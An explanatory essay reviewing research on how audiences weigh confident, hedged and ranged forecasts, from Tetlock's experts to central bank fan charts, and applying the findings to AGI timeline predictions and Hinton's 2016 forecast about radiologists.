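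In *Competing to Be Certain (But Wrong)*, Radzevick and Moore (2011) had advisers sell their advice to other participants. The advisers were overconfident, which helped them sell, and they were more overconfident when they competed for customers than when each was paired with one customer. Crossing Wall Street's *Humans prefer cockiness to expertise* reposts a press account of what appears to be the same research. In that account, customers could see how confident each adviser was before they paid, but not the adviser's answer. They tended to avoid advisers who had been wrong in earlier rounds, but their preference for confidence outweighed this.

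The heads of AI companies are in a similar position, since investors can see how confident they are years before anyone can check the dates they predict. If they respond to competition as these advisers did, rivalry between the companies may explain some of the boldness of their forecasts. But their reputations must last longer than a few rounds, which may hold them back.

### Famous pundits and accurate ones

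*Overcoming Our Aversion to Acknowledging Our Ignorance* (Cato Unbound, 2011), an essay by the psychologist Philip Tetlock and Dan Gardner, describes a study in which Tetlock collected some 28,000 predictions from about 280 economists, political scientists, intelligence analysts and journalists and compared them with what happened. The average expert did only slightly better than random guessing, and slightly worse than a simple rule that predicted more of the same. In an interview with Knowledge at Wharton, *Wharton's Philip Tetlock discusses his book, 'Expert Political Judgment'*, he said that events the experts were 90% sure of happened about 70% of the time.

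The accurate experts thought differently from the rest, but had no better qualifications or access to secrets. Tetlock called them "foxes", who draw on many sources, often change direction in mid-argument and are comfortable saying "maybe". The "hedgehogs", who did worse than chance, explain most things with one big idea and are far more likely to call an event certain or impossible.

Long-range forecasts were especially inaccurate. In *The problem with punditry*, Tetlock reports that optimists gave a 65% probability to favorable ten-year scenarios that came true 15% of the time, and pessimists gave 70% to bleak ones that came true 12% of the time. Hedgehogs made more mistakes than foxes but had more Google hits. In a passage from his book quoted in The New Atlantis, he writes that experts in demand were more overconfident than colleagues who worked "far from the limelight".

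This is good evidence that prominence and accuracy can diverge, but it doesn't establish why. Reporters may seek out confident people, or people may grow more confident as reporters call them. Tetlock favours the first explanation, giving the example of a television producer choosing between an expert who is sure of a coup in Saudi Arabia and one who expects things to stay much as they are. But the first expert also has the more exciting story. A pundit who was certain that nothing would happen in Saudi Arabia probably wouldn't get on television either. Similarly, a forecast of AGI in 2027 is more exciting than a forecast of AGI in 2050, regardless of how confidently either is made.

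People who buy forecasts often don't check them. Gardner and Tetlock tell a story about the economist Kenneth Arrow, who worked as a statistician for the US Army in the Second World War and found that its month-ahead weather forecasts were worthless. He was told that the commanding general knew this but needed them "for planning purposes". In a reply to their essay, the economist Robin Hanson argued that people often use predictions to show which side they are on or to signal authority, and so care little about accuracy.

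### Hesitant advisers and uncertain advice

*Do People Inherently Dislike Uncertain Advice?* (Gaertig and Simmons, 2018) examines whether people dislike uncertainty itself, which would make forecasters who give a range less influential. Gaertig and Simmons suspected that earlier researchers had confused advisers who seem unsure with advice that states how uncertain an event is. They separated the two in 11 studies, in which 4,806 people saw advice and then forecast events such as the results of sports matches.

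Chicago Booth Review's *Why Uncertain Advice Might Be Better Than Overconfidence* (2020) reports that people gave lower ratings to advisers who began with "I am not sure, but I think". They rated other uncertain advice at least as highly as a flat prediction, such as that the Chicago Cubs had a 57% chance of winning, that the Cubs were more likely to win, or that two basketball teams would score between 197 and 217 points. When choosing between two advisers, most people picked the one whose advice included the uncertainty. The one exception was the word "probably", which people disliked from an adviser who otherwise seemed confident.

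On this evidence, a forecaster who says "I'm not sure, but maybe 2027" would lose more trust than one who says "a 15% chance in 2027".

*Are People More or Less Likely to Follow Advice* (Gaertig and Simmons, 2023) reports 12 more studies, with 17,615 people, that tested whether people follow advice rather than how they rate the adviser. Each person made a prediction, then saw the best guess of a statistical model or another person. At least half also saw a range, such as a 75% chance that two American football teams would score between 30 and 60 points, with a best guess of 45. In most of the studies, people then chose whether to submit their own prediction or the adviser's, and earned a small bonus if it was accurate.

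| What people predicted | People | Chose the best guess alone | Chose the best guess with a range |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Basketball scores, one choice for all games | 376 | 10.4% | 17.5% |
| Baseball hits | 1,076 | 50.6% | 49.6% |
| Baseball hits, with random advice | 1,233 | 31.1% | 35.4% |
| American football scores | 3,842 | 30.4% | 33.1% |
| Other people's preferences | 1,959 | 34.8% | 40.6% with a 75% range, 40.8% with a 95% range |

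The range made people more likely to follow the advice in 11 of the 12 studies, and the difference was statistically significant in seven. In the sports studies, the difference was typically about three percentage points. The researchers suggest that people may doubt anyone who claims to know exactly what will happen, or may use the range to check whether their own guess is reasonable.

Two of the studies measured how far people moved towards the advice:

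weight of advice = (final prediction – first prediction) / (advice – first prediction)

Someone who first guesses 2050, hears a forecast of 2030 and settles on 2040 has given the forecast a weight of 0.5. In July 2020, 3,622 people predicted how many Americans would have died of COVID-19 by 1 August. On average, they gave advice a weight of 0.48 when it was a best guess alone and 0.52 when it included a range. If the same weights applied in the first example, adding a range to the 2030 forecast would move the final answer by less than ten months.

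The effect is small, and most participants counted in the table kept their own prediction whatever form the advice took, even though the model was usually more accurate. In a study that compared good and random advice directly, adding a range made both more persuasive by about the same amount. Forecasters can therefore gain a little credibility by giving a range, whether or not their forecasts are accurate.

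### What a wide range seems to mean

Other researchers have found that people misread ranges. In *Climate scientists' wide prediction intervals are more likely*, Løhre, Juanchich and colleagues told people about two teams of climate scientists. For example, one team predicted a temperature rise of 1.1 to 6.4 °C and the other a rise of 2.2 to 5.4 °C. The first range contains all of the second, so it must be at least as likely to be right.

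In five experiments with 923 people, most reasonably said that the wide range conveyed more uncertainty than the narrow one. But when asked which range was more certain to be correct, only about 40% chose the wide one. Many people seem to take a wide range as a sign that the scientists don't know much. This could hurt honest AI forecasters, whose ranges often cover decades. These results don't contradict Gaertig and Simmons, who compared advice with and without a range, not wide ranges with narrow ones.

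Palmeira and Heath (2025), in *When less confident forecasts signal more expertise*, found that reflective thinkers saw moderately confident advisers as more expert than highly confident ones, except when the situation was fairly certain. Hedging may therefore appeal to some people and put off others.

### Officials and numbers

Intelligence analysts have long preferred phrases such as "a real possibility" to percentages, partly because they fear that a number will look more scientific than it is and push leaders into action. In *Behavioral Consequences of Probabilistic Precision*, Friedman, Lerner and Zeckhauser (2017) tested this fear with survey experiments that gave some national security professionals assessments in numbers and others assessments in words.

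Officials who saw numerical probabilities were less willing to support risky actions and more open to gathering further information, so they may handle "a 20% chance by 2030" more carefully than "a serious possibility". But when officials made the estimates themselves, Friedman and colleagues found that putting a figure on a judgement magnified overconfidence, especially among the people who were worst at judging.

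This kind of overconfidence may be easy to reduce. In *The World is More Uncertain Than You Think*, Friedman (2025) studied 1,894 national security officials and found that two minutes of training significantly improved their performance.

The 2017 result concerns how people express a probability and doesn't cover the effect of giving a date. It also doesn't show which AI policies officials would consider risky. Some see slowing down while China continues as the risky action, and others see continuing that way.

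### After a forecast misses

Most of these experiments barely examine what happens after a forecaster makes a mistake. *Anchors aweigh?*, by McMahon, Naylor and colleagues, reports one designed around a missed forecast, using an imaginary central bank's inflation predictions. The paper describes the British sample as 1,600 people in one place and 1,600 observations in another. Each person went through the experiment twice, so there were probably about 800 people.

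Participants saw 12 years of past inflation and forecasts and predicted inflation for the next three years. They then saw the bank's forecast, either as a single line or as a fan chart, which surrounds the line with a shaded band that has a 70% or 90% chance of containing actual inflation. Next they learned the first year's actual inflation, which differed from the forecast by an amount the researchers had assigned at random. Finally, the bank issued an updated forecast. Participants could revise their predictions at each stage.

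| Stage | Predictions within half a point of the bank's, for the last year | Effect of a fan chart on the average distance from the bank's forecast |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Before the bank's forecast | 65% | |
| After the forecast | 90% | 0.03 points further away |
| After the miss | 65% | Up to 0.25 points closer |
| After the updated forecast | 84% | No significant difference |

The single line was slightly more persuasive at first, but after one miss the bank lost its influence on the group as a whole. The fan chart preserved that influence when the miss was "unlucky", meaning that it moved inflation away from where the bank expected it to end up. The benefit was largest, at 0.25 percentage points, when inflation came in far too high.

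McMahon and colleagues call the fan chart an "insurance policy" and argue that its benefit probably outweighs its initial drawback, but their own averages offer less support. Across all the misses, lucky and unlucky, people who had seen the fan chart ended up only about 0.01 points closer to the bank. That difference could easily be chance, and it is smaller than the chart's initial drawback of 0.03 points. Whether the chart is worth using depends on how often bad misses happen, and they may be common in AI if the long-range forecasts that Tetlock scored are any guide.

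In a separate part of the research, the team showed several kinds of chart to 300 members of the public and 75 experts. A chart with a single line contains no information about uncertainty, so the correct answer to "How much uncertainty does this chart show?" was "Can't tell". Half of the public gave that answer, and most of the rest thought there was little uncertainty. Experts were much more likely to notice that the information was missing. A headline that gives one year for AGI probably misleads readers in the same way, even if the forecaster never claimed to be sure.

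The bank in the experiment could repair much of the damage from a missed forecast by immediately issuing a new one, but the researchers were paying participants to read it. The researchers warn that real audiences may stop listening after a bad miss. AI forecasters have the same problem. When Kokotajlo's group revised its dates, newspapers covered the change as a postponement.

### Three dates for losing jobs to AI

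Menon and Zhang (2025), in *Future Shock or Future Shrug?*, directly tested the effect of dates in AI forecasts. In March 2024 they surveyed 2,440 American adults. A control group read no forecast, and the other three groups read that "transformative AI" would cause job losses by 2026, 2030 or 2060. Everyone then answered questions about their worries and about three policies: universal basic income, limits on automation, and money for retraining.

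The nearer dates did not generally make people more worried or more supportive of the policies. When the researchers combined the three groups, reading a forecast raised concern about unemployment but did not change policy preferences. Only the 2060 forecast significantly raised worry about losing jobs within ten years, which is odd because it put the job losses furthest away, 36 years off. People may have dismissed 2026, then less than two years off, as absurd. With so many comparisons, the result could also be due to chance.

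This experiment comes closest to testing what an AI date does, and it counts against the idea that a near date alone wins public support for action. It can't rule out a small effect, though. If its four groups were equal in size, each had about 610 people. On a yes-or-no question that splits opinion evenly, two groups of that size must differ by nearly six percentage points for the difference to be statistically significant. The experiment would probably have missed an effect as small as the one Gaertig and Simmons found for ranges.

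Menon and Zhang's participants also read one short message in a survey. They give up nothing by supporting a policy, and they can't make money or change careers by believing the date.

### Hinton and the radiologists

Medical students have to commit years of their lives to a job whose future is uncertain. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a computer scientist who later shared a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, told a conference in Toronto that "people should stop training radiologists now". He thought it was obvious that AI would interpret X-rays and other scans better than radiologists within five years. He immediately added that it might take ten, but people who quote him usually leave that out.

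American doctors train in radiology for about five years after medical school. A doctor who believed Hinton and was about to start in 2016 would have expected to qualify just as machines took over the work.

Gong and colleagues surveyed 322 Canadian medical students and reported in 2019 that 29% expected AI to replace radiologists in the foreseeable future, while about two-thirds expected it to reduce demand for them. Roughly one in six of those who would otherwise have ranked radiology first said anxiety about AI had put them off, though this was only a dozen or so people. Sit and colleagues surveyed 484 students in Britain and reported in 2020 that 49% were less likely to consider radiology because of AI.

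Neither survey isolates Hinton's influence, because students were also reading about new AI systems that interpreted scans, and many other people were making similar predictions. The surveys recorded what students said they might do, and students who felt strongly about AI may have been more likely to answer.

American radiology programmes offered a record 1,208 training places in 2025, 4% more than the year before, according to an article by Deena Mousa in the magazine *Works in Progress*. But the number of places mostly reflects what hospitals want and can pay for. If a specialty has more applicants than places, a forecast can frighten some students away without leaving any places empty. Annual counts of applicants, compared with those for other specialties, would be a better test of whether the forecast changed anyone's career.

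Hinton told the *New York Times* in 2025 that he had spoken too broadly. He said he had meant only image analysis, and had been wrong about the timing but not the direction. Radiologists also talk to patients, advise other doctors and perform procedures, and demand for them had grown. If training programmes had followed his advice, hospitals would have been short of radiologists even with good AI tools. The students who ignored him did well. By 2025, American radiologists earned about $520,000 a year on average, 48% more than in 2015.

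### Judging advice and choosing what to fund

Most of these experiments showed people a forecast and asked what they thought of it. Outside the laboratory, an editor, a search engine or a friend has usually chosen the forecasts people see. A careful range might therefore persuade its readers but have little influence because few people see it. This could reconcile Tetlock's results with those of Gaertig and Simmons, since confidence may help a forecast reach an audience while a range helps convince them. None of the studies followed a forecast from its selection to its effect on readers.

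The stakes in the football studies were also small: an exactly correct prediction earned 25 cents. *Advice taking when the stakes are high* (2025) studied contestants on a television game show, who risked much more and did so in public. Laboratory researchers have generally found that people give advice too little weight, but the contestants gave it relatively high weight and asked for it more often when the stakes were higher. Their estimates did not improve much. The researchers concluded that tightly controlled experiments may misrepresent how people take advice in such settings. Fund managers and ministers may also differ from paid survey participants, though not necessarily in the same way as the contestants.

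The experiments also rewarded people for being right about the event, whereas investors can profit by correctly predicting what other investors will do. Someone who thinks AGI in 2027 is very unlikely may still buy shares in chip makers if they expect others to believe the date. Similarly, some people probably sold card companies' shares in February 2026 without believing Citrini's story.
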